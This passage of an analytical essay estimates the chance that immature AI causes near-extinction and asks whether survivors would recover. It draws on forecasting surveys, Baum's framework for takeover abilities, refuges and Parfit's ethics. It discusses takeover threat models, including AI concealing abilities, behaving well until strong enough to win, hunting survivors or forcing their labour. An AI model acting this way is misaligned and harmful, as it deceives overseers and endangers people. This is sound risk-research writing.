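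Even with the right subtraction, we don't know how much of the 0.6% or 2.0% comes from immature AI. The Metaculus figures also include takeovers by a superintelligence, which might keep a few people alive, a possibility that Levin's estimates allow for.

### The 2022 tournament

Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave separate forecasts for AI catastrophe and AI extinction. Hadshar reports the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

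| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |
| Difference | 1.75 points | 9 points |

Both groups thought that most AI catastrophes would not cause extinction. One argument in the tournament was that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill people in remote places.

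The difference covers almost all of the chance of near-extinction, but it also covers disasters that kill 820 million people and leave more than 7 billion. If every share of deaths between 10% and 100% were equally likely, near-extinction would make up about 6% of the difference, a chance of 0.1% for the superforecasters and 0.5% for the experts. If instead every doubling in the number of survivors were equally likely, so that 10,000 to 20,000 survivors was as likely as 1 billion to 2 billion, near-extinction would make up 80% of the difference, or 1.4% and 7.2%. The forecasts give no reason to prefer either assumption, so they set an upper limit on the chance of near-extinction but give little indication of how far below it the true chance is.

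*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up project in 2023 that used a higher threshold. Over eight weeks, 11 people who were very worried about AI discussed their differences with 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters.

| By 2100 | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years | 32% | 1% |
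| AI causes an existential catastrophe | 20% | 0.12% |

The sceptics considered mass death about eight times as likely as an existential catastrophe, defined here as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, while the worried group considered it only 1.6 times as likely. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that sceptics may have expected people in remote places to be hard to kill, or society to respond successfully to an extreme disaster. But the two groups' estimates for mass death also differed by a factor of 32, so they disagreed about much more than whether a few people would survive.

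These are the published forecasts closest to near-extinction, but a death toll of 60% would still leave 3.3 billion people alive, eight times the maximum for near-extinction. The organisers also chose the participants because they disagreed, so the medians reflect the views of those 22 people, not of experts in general.

The groups differed less about the distant future. The worried group put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Severe harm here includes extinction, a halving of the population and a collapse in well-being. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic didn't expect this until 2450. If the sceptics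 are right, the world could spend centuries with AIs that are very capable but not in charge, which would give immature AIs much more time to do damage.

### How well the forecasters have done

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of them and finds that both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. For example, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

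Faster progress would presumably have raised their estimates of the danger. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, but at 1% if AI that could fully replace human labour arrived by 2070. Experts' estimates were 2% and 6% respectively. The low forecasts from 2022 are therefore probably too low by the forecasters' own reasoning.

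This doesn't show that the experts were right about the risk. The institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on long-term dangers. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion changed neither side's views much.

### Forecasts and statements from 2026

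The newest large survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from May and June. Respondents estimated the chance that AI directly causes a global catastrophe under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
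|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The survey included no question about 95% of people dying. If the forecast from the last Ragnarök question and the 22% for extinction also applied here, the chance of near-extinction by 2100 would be 0.5% with slow progress and 2.3% with rapid progress. These results combine the opinions of two different groups, but the one for rapid progress is close to the Metaculus figure of 2.0%.

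The AI that best fits the description "immature" lies somewhere between the AIs in these two scenarios. An assistant would be dangerous mainly if a malicious person used it, and an AI that outperformed humans at physical work might soon be able to manage without them.

The experts thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Some forecasters expected such events to lead to protective rules before anything killed 10% of humanity.

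Other surveys count events far smaller than a global catastrophe as catastrophic. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts and, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, counted more than a million deaths, or $100 billion in losses, as catastrophic. Near-extinction would cause at least 7,800 times as many deaths as that threshold.

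AI researchers' private estimates became a public controversy in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post with over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his estimate as ">10% within the next decade".

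Taken literally, Hubinger's estimate covers only outcomes with no survivors. It is at least twice the probability that the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave for a much milder outcome, the death of 10% of people, over a longer period and assuming rapid progress. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and was worried about future systems that could improve themselves, so the estimate is mainly about superintelligence. A colleague, Samuel Marks, used wording that could include near-extinction, "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", but gave no number.

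Statements by other well-known figures are just as hard to convert into a probability of near-extinction. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has given a 10% to 20% chance of extinction, and Dario Amodei a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a phrase that implies no particular death toll. According to Axios, Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess.

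Paul Christiano is unusual in talking about mass death. When he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote that if humanity permanently lost control of a superintelligence, "most people could die". *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* cites his earlier guess of a 20% chance that most humans die. But "most" could mean just over half, which would leave up to 4.1 billion people alive.

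### Judging AI by its abilities

Instead of asking people for a number, an analyst can list the abilities an AI would need and check whether it has them. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, did this with a simple formula:

R = P(able to take over) × P(takeover and catastrophe, given that ability)

The first factor depends on six abilities: improving its own intelligence, planning strategically, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology, and earning money or running an economy. The second depends on whether the AI has dangerous goals.

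Baum concluded that the models of 2024 had a low, perhaps very low, chance of being able to take over. They were weakest at planning. When researchers asked GPT-4 for sentences that would still make sense with the words in reverse order, it gave "We need both to survive", which makes no sense reversed. Baum didn't put the chance at zero, because the models might have undiscovered abilities or be hiding some, and nobody knows for certain which abilities a takeover requires. He gave no exact figure because the six abilities affect one another in complicated ways and experts were divided on how far the underlying technology could go.

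Baum's assessment of language models is out of date. He thought they could help human hackers but were a long way from carrying out attacks by themselves. They did so in the security incidents of 2026. He also wrote that the concern would be much bigger if AI were doing most of the cutting-edge work on new models. Axios reports that in the past year AI has become dramatically better at speeding up AI research.

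The formula also leaves out near-extinction caused by an immature AI. Such an AI can't take over, so the first factor is zero, which makes the risk it calculates zero too. But helping to kill billions of people takes fewer abilities than a takeover. Making a pathogen, for example, might require biological skill and human helpers but not the ability to run an economy.

### Reference classes

Forecasters often start with how frequently something happened in a reference class, a group of similar past events, and then adjust. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, applied this approach to an AI that surpasses humans in general and estimated the chance of extinction by 2070 at between one in 10,000 and one in six. The averages ranged from about 0.03% to 4%, depending on the method.

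| Reference class | Average chance of extinction within 50 years |
|---|---|
| Other alleged threats to humanity, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0.005% |
| Species that encounter a much more intelligent one | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and medicines | 2.3% |

The estimate depends greatly on the choice of reference class and on choices within that class. About half of the species of very large animals died out after humans arrived. If only humans count as a newly intelligent species, that suggests a 50% chance. But the other great apes are intelligent too and have not caused extinctions. Averaging over all eight species of great ape gives 6%, and averaging over 450 species of primate gives 0.1%.

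The figure for inventions has a different weakness. No invention has yet caused human extinction, so the result depends on what one assumes before looking at any evidence. Freitas-Groff used a standard starting assumption which, after n threatening inventions and no extinctions, gives the next one a chance of

0.5 / (n + 1)

If 20 inventions once seemed threatening, the chance would be 2.4%, and if 100 did, it would be 0.5%. People could argue at length about the right number.

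Critics call this sort of dispute "reference-class tennis", because each side answers with the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some reference classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows what a person has to believe to reach a high estimate. In this case, they mainly have to believe that AI will treat humans as humans treated other animals.

Freitas-Groff's extinction figures explicitly leave out falls in population, so the American bison counts as a survivor even though hunters reduced it from tens of millions to fewer than a thousand. Species like the bison would be a better reference class for near-extinction than the mammoth, but still an imperfect one, because people stopped the killing and protected the remaining animals.

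### A chain of probabilities

Forecasters can also multiply the conditional probabilities of successive steps. Hadshar quotes an example by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which concerns AI that seeks power by 2070. Carlsmith gave 65% to people being able to build sufficiently advanced AI, 80% to their having strong incentives to do so, 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than attractive but dangerous ones, and 65% to some of these AIs then seeking power in a highly damaging way:

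65% × 80% × 40% × 65% ≈ 14%

Hadshar lists this result beside forecasts of the death of 10% of humanity. But Carlsmith's example of high damage is a loss of more than $1 trillion, which wouldn't necessarily kill anyone.

The four conditions for near-extinction can form a similar chain. The inputs below are purely illustrative. The low column is for readers who think existing defences are strong, and the high column is for readers who expect them to fail fairly often.

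| Step, by 2100 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| An immature AI, or a person using one, starts an attack or a serious accident | 10% | 60% |
| The means can kill billions of people | 2% | 20% |
| Defences fail until at least 95% are dead | 1% | 20% |
| Some people survive | 50% | 95% |
| Near-extinction | 0.001% | 2.3% |

The high result is about 2,300 times the low one, although no single input differs by more than a factor of 20. Someone who finds both columns equally believable should put the chance at about 1.1%, the average of the two results. Nearly all of that comes from the high column, so even a modest suspicion that the high inputs are right affects the estimate more than the exact values of the low inputs do.

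The step about defences affects the results most. The evidence for giving it a low value is fairly good, since even the worst published estimate for nuclear war has 85% of people dying, and no known epidemic has come close to killing 95% of people worldwide. The step about survivors has the least effect on the chance of near-extinction but a large effect on the chance of extinction. In the high column, lowering the chance of survivors from 95% to 50% would cut the chance of near-extinction by about half and make extinction ten times as likely.

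Multiplying a chain of probabilities like this can easily give too low a result if people estimate each step separately and forget that an attacker who gets past one obstacle is more likely to get past the next. Each extra step also lowers the product unless the estimates for the other steps rise to compensate.

The two camps in the AI debate also disagree about long chains of argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that sceptics tended to doubt the usefulness of theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader commented that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. Another said the worried group began its own case by arguing that survival requires many things to go right. That argument is also a chain, but multiplying its probabilities gives the chance of survival. If ten things must go right and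 each has a 95% chance, humanity has only about a 60% chance of surviving. The risk can therefore look tiny or large depending on whether a person thinks disaster or survival is the outcome that requires many things to happen.

### Forecasts that can't pay out

Forecasting websites reward accuracy, but a disaster that killed 95% of people would probably destroy the website too, so anyone who had correctly bet on it would collect nothing. On Manifold, people can bet play money on whether AI will kill more than 5% of humanity within a three-month period before 2030 (*Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*). Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in a comment there that in most such cases AI would kill everyone, so the market is about the narrower case in which many people die but Manifold can still settle the bets. He thought the most likely way for that to happen was somebody using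 a weaker AI to make a pandemic, and wondered whether that would count.

Suppose that traders believe a disaster has a 10% chance, but that the market could pay out in only a fifth of the cases where one happens. A trader who cares only about winnings ignores the other four-fifths, which leaves a 2% chance of a disaster in which the market pays and a 90% chance of no disaster. The price would settle at 2 / 92, or about 2%, even though every trader believed the chance of disaster was 10%.

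The distortion may be smaller on Metaculus, because few current forecasters will be alive in 2100 to benefit from a good score, whether or not there is a catastrophe. They therefore have little incentive to lie or to think hard about their forecasts.

The 2022 tournament tried to solve this by rewarding people for predicting what the other participants would forecast. The superforecasters who did best at this put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. The lower figure could be more reliable, but Hadshar notes that superforecasters owed their advantage to predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members have often discussed forecasts together.

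### Disasters with more than one cause

A nuclear war started by an AI could count as both an AI catastrophe and a nuclear one. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4% and the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2.13%, which add up to 6.1%. If half of the AI catastrophes were nuclear wars that forecasters had counted in both figures, the combined risk would be 5.1%.

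On the other hand, the 2.6% may leave out much of the danger from malicious people. Metaculus asks about an AI "failure-mode", but an AI that helps a terrorist design a virus has done what its user wanted, so a forecaster might reasonably count the result as a biological disaster.

Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey disagreed about how well AI can be separated from other causes of catastrophe. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial in their own right. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Part of that difference may reflect what people would blame on AI rather than how many people would die.

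### Too few forecasters

The questions that matter most for near-extinction have some of the fewest forecasters. About 1,800 people have forecast extinction on Metaculus, but only 44 have forecast whether it would follow a fall in the world population below 400 million. The three Ragnarök questions also had different numbers of forecasters, so the 2.6% may not match what any one person believes.

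A forecast with few participants can change a lot without any news. On the Metaculus question *Will human population size recover to 5 billion by 3000CE*, the estimated chance of recovery after a near-extinction was 75% with 28 forecasters and 60.6% with 31.

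## Whether the survivors would recover

On Metaculus, recovery means a return to 5 billion people by the year 3000, which is a modest target. If 410 million people survived a disaster in 2100, the population could reach it by growing less than 0.3% a year. Extinction is unlikely as long as hundreds of thousands of people survive in many separate places, but they are less certain to rebuild an industrial society or return to today's numbers. Most research on recovery also assumes that the disaster is over, which might not be true if the AI that caused it was still running.

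### Staying alive

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* (2020), Luisa Rodriguez considers whether the survivors of three imagined disasters would die out within about a generation.

| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction, in her judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure and a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
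| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, plus biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even if the climate and infrastructure are undamaged. For a population near 400 million, she is more optimistic than the Metaculus forecasters, who gave a 22% chance of extinction within 20 years.

Rodriguez's optimism depends partly on a "grace period" in which people live on leftover supplies while they learn to farm, fish or hunt. The supplies would last billions of people only several months to a year, so she expects violent competition until few enough people remain to live on what is left. A population of hundreds of millions or fewer might have enough for a decade or more. For 800,000 people, even the scarcest goods would in theory last 50 years, but food spoils and petrol goes bad after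 about five years. She warns that her sources for these estimates are particularly poor.

The cause of the deaths would also affect the grace period. A fast pandemic would leave the few survivors with full warehouses. A famine that killed 95% of humanity would kill most of its victims after food stocks had run out, so the survivors would have tools and vehicles but little to eat.

Many people already have the skills to survive. Rodriguez estimates that between 1 and 2 billion people are subsistence farmers and expects at least a tenth of them to still have what they need to grow food. The Earth could support only about 10 million hunter-gatherers, but perhaps as many as 3 billion people using advanced traditional farming. But well-equipped explorers have often starved in places where local people lived comfortably. Members of the Franklin expedition, for example, died in the Arctic because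 they couldn't hunt as the Inuit did. However, Rodriguez found that a popular survival handbook contained almost all the knowledge such explorers had lacked.

Her other main argument is that if there are many separate groups of survivors, it is hard to wipe out all of them. It may take only about 100 to 1,000 people to repopulate the planet. The table applies her method to groups of 1,000 people, assuming that each group has a 99% chance of dying out and that the groups' chances are independent.

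| Survivors | Groups | Chance that every group dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 8,000 | Practically zero |
| 800,000 | 800 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 80,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 8,000 | 8 | 92% |

Very small groups would also have to find one another. Rodriguez calculates that if 800,000 survivors lived in groups of ten, each group would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another. Roads, rivers, fires and radios would help. Fear of infection could keep groups apart, especially after an engineered pandemic, but she doubts that thousands of groups would all avoid one another for a generation.

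### Rebuilding numbers

*Population After a Catastrophe*, by a researcher at CEARCH, compares three models of population growth and concludes that a full recovery is unlikely.

The simplest model predicts that the population would return to its old level or higher, but it assumes that people multiply until they run out of resources, which they don't do today. Canada and Australia have abundant resources but too few births to replace their populations, while women in much poorer Nigeria have about five children each.

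Another way to model recovery is by family size. If women had an average of four children who reached adulthood, the population would double every generation, and 410 million people would become 8.2 billion in a little over four generations. But culture changes slowly, so a woman who had planned to have one or two children would probably not want five because society had collapsed, even if contraceptives were scarce and she could no longer count on a pension.

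The last model is the demographic transition, in which death rates fall before birth rates and the population booms in between. With books and machines to copy, survivors would probably modernise much faster than people did after 1800. The boom would then be shorter, and the population would peak well below the 10 billion or so that demographers currently project. If survivors failed to modernise, the population could grow as slowly as it did from 1000 to 1500, and at that rate it would take about 2,900 years to go from 410 million to 8.2 billion.

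The CEARCH researcher also worries that the surviving population might grow for a while and then shrink again. Every wealthy country except Israel has too few births to replace its population. If the survivors' descendants followed the same pattern, their numbers would start to fall from a lower peak, leaving fewer people and less time to find a solution. The societies that did grow back might be poor, authoritarian or restrictive towards women, or they might simply care more about the future.

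One reader objected that some group with large families, such as the Amish, would eventually make up most of the population. The researcher replied that such groups tend to have fewer children as they grow and mix with others. In a 2011 survey, American Mormons reported 2.6 children on average, compared with 1.8 for the general population. But the researcher conceded that such a group would be far more likely to become the majority after a catastrophe. The researcher also conceded that low fertility would not cause literal extinction, because a population too small to maintain industry would go back to having large families.

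The argument about culture fits people in rich countries best, and they might be a minority of the survivors, especially after a worldwide failure of power and transport. Families are larger in poor farming regions, so the population might grow faster than the CEARCH researcher expects. Industrialization was under way in 1800, when the world had only about 1 billion people, so civilization doesn't need 8 billion.

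### Rebuilding industry

Luisa Rodriguez also wrote a draft in 2019 and 2020 about whether survivors who had lost both farming and industry would regain them. She posted it in 2022 with a warning that parts were likely to be substantially wrong.

Farming is the easier part to recover. She thinks survivors would regain it within years if the climate allowed, because people invented it independently in several regions after the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago.

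The Industrial Revolution started only once, in Britain, which could mean that it required very rare conditions. But goods and ideas already travelled so widely that other countries copied it before they could have started their own. Some historians think that ancient Rome and Song-dynasty China, which had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery, came close to industrialising and were unlucky. Others think Britain's combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention was exceptional.

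Rodriguez treats the wait for an industrial revolution as random, with the same chance each year. The probability that one happens within t years of the start of farming is then

P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

If the average wait between farming and industry is 10,000 years, there is a 90% chance that industry appears between about 500 and 30,000 years after farming. In the pessimistic version, which assumes that Britain was very lucky, the average is 90,000 years.

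She then estimates how much faster or slower things would go the second time.

| Difference from the first time | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but many leftover materials and machines | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge from books and objects | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
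| Hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All together | About 3 to 90 times |

This gives 100 to 3,700 years with the shorter average wait and 1,000 to 33,000 years with the longer one. Most of the improvement comes from institutions and values, and Rodriguez calls her estimate of their effect very speculative. Without that effect, the first range becomes roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years.

There is better evidence that energy and written knowledge would remain. In 2018, a single American surface mine produced about 100 million tons of coal, twice what all of Britain produced in 1850. About 80,000 of the world's 2.6 million libraries are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where books keep well. But people can lose a skill even when examples of what it produced survive. The method of making Roman concrete was mostly lost until 1824,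 though the Pantheon was still standing. Small populations are especially likely to lose skills, because most pupils end up worse than their teachers and a small population has fewer pupils who surpass them.

Rodriguez puts the chance of recovering a technological civilization at between 97% and 99.99% if natural disasters were the only threat in the meantime. That range assumes a natural extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. The draft also gives a much higher rate of 1 in 14,000, based on how long our species has survived. At that rate, a population that needed 33,000 years to recover would have only about a 9% chance of lasting that long. Rodriguez has since become more pessimistic, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for far longer than that.

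These waits apply to survivors who have lost industry completely. After a milder near-extinction, some of the hundreds of millions still alive might keep part of it going. According to *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), which models repeated collapse and recovery, preparing in advance can also increase the share of civilization that recovers and shorten the delay. Its examples are stores of essential knowledge and the Svalbard seed vault, which holds more than a million seed samples.

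### When the attacker was an AI

After an attack by an AI, the survivors' prospects would depend on what happened to the AI and its machines. A nuclear war might destroy the data centres along with the power grid. The survivors would then be rid of the AI but would also have lost any knowledge stored only on computers.

A pandemic would leave equipment intact, so there would be at least twenty times as many vehicles, tools and solar panels per person as there are today. Small AI models that run on a laptop might help people learn to farm or repair a generator. But the undamaged data centres could still contain the AI that had attacked, and people who restored the electricity might restart it without realising.

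An AI that was still running would undermine Rodriguez's argument about separate groups, because it could threaten all of them. If there were a 10% chance that it would eventually find and kill every group, the risk of extinction would be at least 10%, whether there were 80 groups or 400,000. An immature AI would struggle to hunt survivors for long without people to maintain it. It might instead use the forced labor of some survivors to become self-sufficient before the others had rebuilt. Humanity would then survive but might never regain control of its future.

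Sienicki and Sienicki count that outcome as a permanent loss, so it lowers their Q, the chance of avoiding any such loss after a catastrophe. Multiplying the separate chances of avoiding extinction, collapse and loss of influence usually gives the wrong Q, because the same events affect all three.

The example below uses invented numbers for near-extinction caused by AI.

| What happens to the AI | Chance of near-extinction | Q | Chance of a permanent loss |
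|---|---|---|---|
| It stops | 0.8% | 95% | 0.04% |
| It keeps running | 0.2% | 30% | 0.14% |
| Total | 1% | 82% | 0.18% |

The AI keeps running in only a fifth of these near-extinctions, but those cases account for almost four-fifths of the risk of permanent loss. If better safeguards prevented half of the cases in which the AI stops, the chance of near-extinction would fall to 0.6% and the chance of permanent loss to 0.16%. Q would also fall, from 82% to 73%, because the remaining disasters are harder to recover from. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore warn against judging a safety measure by its effect on Q alone.

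They also point out that failing to recover by a particular date doesn't make a loss permanent. If the population were still below 5 billion in 3000, that would count as a failure under the Metaculus question, even if people were thriving.

### What refuges could do

A refuge is a place designed to keep a group of people alive through a catastrophe so that they can help rebuild. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) argues that a refuge is worth building only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilization recover in a way that others could not.

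Beckstead classes runaway AI as "overkill" because such a powerful attacker could probably destroy any survivors easily. In most weaker disasters, he expects many people outside a refuge to survive too, including submarine crews and more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples. A refuge would add little to the world's stock of food or skills, but it might keep a well-supplied group together while other survivors were scattered. His judgment about AI assumes an attacker far stronger than an immature AI, which might be able to kill billions of people but not search every bunker.

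Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, are more hopeful. Their ideal refuge is underground, underwater or in space, completely cut off from the Earth's surface and permanently occupied. It could make food by chemical synthesis and, if underground, get rid of heat through groundwater or ice. They want it to be secret, mainly to protect it from desperate people outside.

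Bunkers would be harder to keep secret from an AI that could read the builders' emails and purchase records before the attack. Their waste heat might also give away their location. Gathering people and supplies in a few places makes sense if the danger is a disease or a dark sky, but it helps an attacker that is looking for them. Against such an attacker, people might be safer spread across thousands of ordinary villages than gathered in a few excellent bunkers.

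Turchin and Green (2018), in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, come closest to considering an immature AI. They imagine a large drone army that attacks people indiscriminately because of a wrong command or a computer virus. People on remote islands without robots could survive until the drones ran out of fuel, batteries or ammunition. Turchin and Green also suggest that a hostile AI might leave small, distant groups alone if they posed no immediate risk and hunting them would take too many resources, though it could still hunt them later.

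One of Turchin and Green's preferred island refuges is Kerguelen, in the southern Indian Ocean. It has about 45 residents and no airport, and it is 3,000 kilometres from Réunion. It also lacks large trees, so survivors might never be able to build ships and leave. New Zealand, by contrast, could keep technology at about a mid-20th-century level and repopulate the world within several centuries, Turchin and Green think. They fear that gangs on the continents would live by looting the remains of the old civilization, because scavenging is easier than making things.

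If the AI were hunting survivors, they would have to choose between hiding and rebuilding. It might ignore a fishing village on Kerguelen but attack New Zealand as soon as people there started making weapons or computers. The places best able to restore civilization would therefore be among the most dangerous until the AI stopped working.

An entire country could serve as a refuge from a pandemic. The Society for Risk Analysis's *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) describes a study by Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams, who found that China and Western Australia both worked as refuges during the first two years of Covid-19. If a country the size of China kept a deadly disease out, its population alone would prevent near-extinction. But nobody was trying to get Covid-19 past the border, whereas an attacker could release a pathogen in several countries at once.

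### Would survivors build such an AI again?

Some survivors might decide never to build a dangerous AI again, but they would find it hard to make everyone else comply. Rodriguez doubts that a general rejection of technology would last, because every group would have to adopt it and keep to it despite the benefits of abandoning it. She also points out that enforcing a ban worldwide would probably require advanced surveillance and weapons.

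A ban on AI alone would be easier to keep than a ban on all technology, since advanced AI needs chips that very few factories can make. If those factories stopped, the survivors might be unable to build a powerful AI for generations, even if they wanted to. By the time their descendants could, nobody alive would remember the disaster, but books would still record that such machines were possible and useful.

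The survivors might not know that AI was involved. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a post on LessWrong, points out that scientists still disagree about where the 1918 influenza began. To show that AI had helped someone make a virus, investigators might need an AI company's chat records, and after a near-extinction the company might no longer exist. The disaster would probably delay AI development for a long time, but there is little reason to expect the delay to be permanent.

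### Failed attacks as warnings

A smaller attack might persuade people to stop dangerous AI before anything killed most of humanity. Writers on AI often call such an event a "warning shot", although AI Impacts defines the term as a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk by making people more concerned.

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes one way humanity could survive as a "cultural plateau", in which the world bans research that would make AI extremely powerful. The paper suggests using accidents to win support for the ban. It also recognises the main difficulty: AI development is a race, so the whole world would have to agree even though each country and company wants the benefits. The paper includes near-extinction among the outcomes to avoid, so the warning would have to come from a much less deadly accident.

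Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that it is ethical to let serious accidents become more likely for the sake of a ban that may never happen. They also doubt that accidents would lead to a ban. Companies could describe a small accident as a fault they can fix, and an enormous one might come too late. A dangerous AI might also behave well until it was strong enough to win, giving no warning. Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use workers' anger about losing their jobs to AI to build a movement for a ban.

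According to *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, an effective warning must come early enough, happen suddenly, shock people, differ from what they expected, and be clearly due to AI. It must also turn people against further AI development, and a suitable policy must be ready. An AI-made pandemic would certainly shock people, but AI's part in it might be impossible to prove, and governments might respond by using more AI to develop vaccines. Cyberattacks are so familiar that people may get used to worse ones, and companies can argue that they need better AI to defend themselves. A striking success with military drones would probably make governments want more AI.

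An event also serves as a warning only if people interpret it as one. A reader of *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* cites the writer Gwern's remark that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because what alarms one person looks like a minor bug to another. The post argues that a disaster will move people to act only if they understand beforehand what it would mean. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says any warnings will probably be unclear, and that they will help much more if people start preparing now.

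The incidents of 2026 support both sides. The July attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, yet it helped prompt Amodei, an industry leader, to call for a slowdown. But security experts disagreed about how much danger the attack revealed, as one would expect from Gwern's remark.

Immature AIs are more likely than a patient superintelligence to give a warning, but most of their premature attacks would be small and easy to dismiss. An attack that killed millions would be much harder to dismiss, but only luck or good defences would have kept it from killing billions.

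## How bad near-extinction is compared with extinction

Near-extinction would kill almost as many people as extinction, but the survivors could have descendants. How much that difference matters depends mainly on how much weight to give people who don't exist yet. Extinction is far worse if they count fully and the survivors would probably recover, but the two outcomes are almost equally bad if only people already alive count.

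### Parfit's comparison

In the best-known version of this comparison, the philosopher Derek Parfit considered peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone (*Reasons and Persons*, 1984). Each outcome is worse than the one before. Parfit thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

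The number of deaths supports the majority's view. With 8.2 billion people alive, killing 99% of them would mean about 8.1 billion deaths, and killing the rest would add only 82 million. But Parfit was thinking of everyone who would never be born. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago, so almost all of human history may still be to come. In 2013, Nick Bostrom conservatively estimated that the future could hold at least 10¹⁶ human lives, more than a million for every person alive now.

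Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the lost happiness. People who care little about the sum of happiness but value science, the arts and progress towards a just world would regret the loss of what future centuries could have achieved. *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023) explores a similar, cultural explanation for why extinction would be bad. People with this view would also care what the survivors of a near-extinction preserved, since a few million farmers without books might take thousands of years to regain today's knowledge.

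Parfit admitted in the same book that he had failed to find a satisfactory theory for choices that affect how many people will live and who they will be. His verdict on the two wars is therefore a considered judgment, not derived from a complete theory.

### What the argument assumes

Parfit's argument works only if future lives count, there would be very many of them, they would be good on the whole, and the survivors of a near-extinction would probably recover.

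The number of future lives depends on how long humanity can avoid extinction from other causes. If it faced a 1% risk every year, it would last another 100 years on average, and 13 billion more people would be born at today's rate of about 130 million births a year. Even if the survivors of the smaller war recovered at once, the second step would be only 1.6 times as great as the first. With a yearly risk of one in a million, it would be about 16,000 times as great. Parfit's claim that the second step is "very much greater" therefore depends on people reducing the risk of extinction to a low level and keeping it there.

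It is also uncertain whether those lives would be good. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that Parfit returned to this question in 2011 and reached no firm conclusion, writing that our descendants "might" make the future very good. Someone who values total happiness must subtract all the suffering, including that of animals. On this view, if the total were negative, a longer future would be worse than a shorter one.

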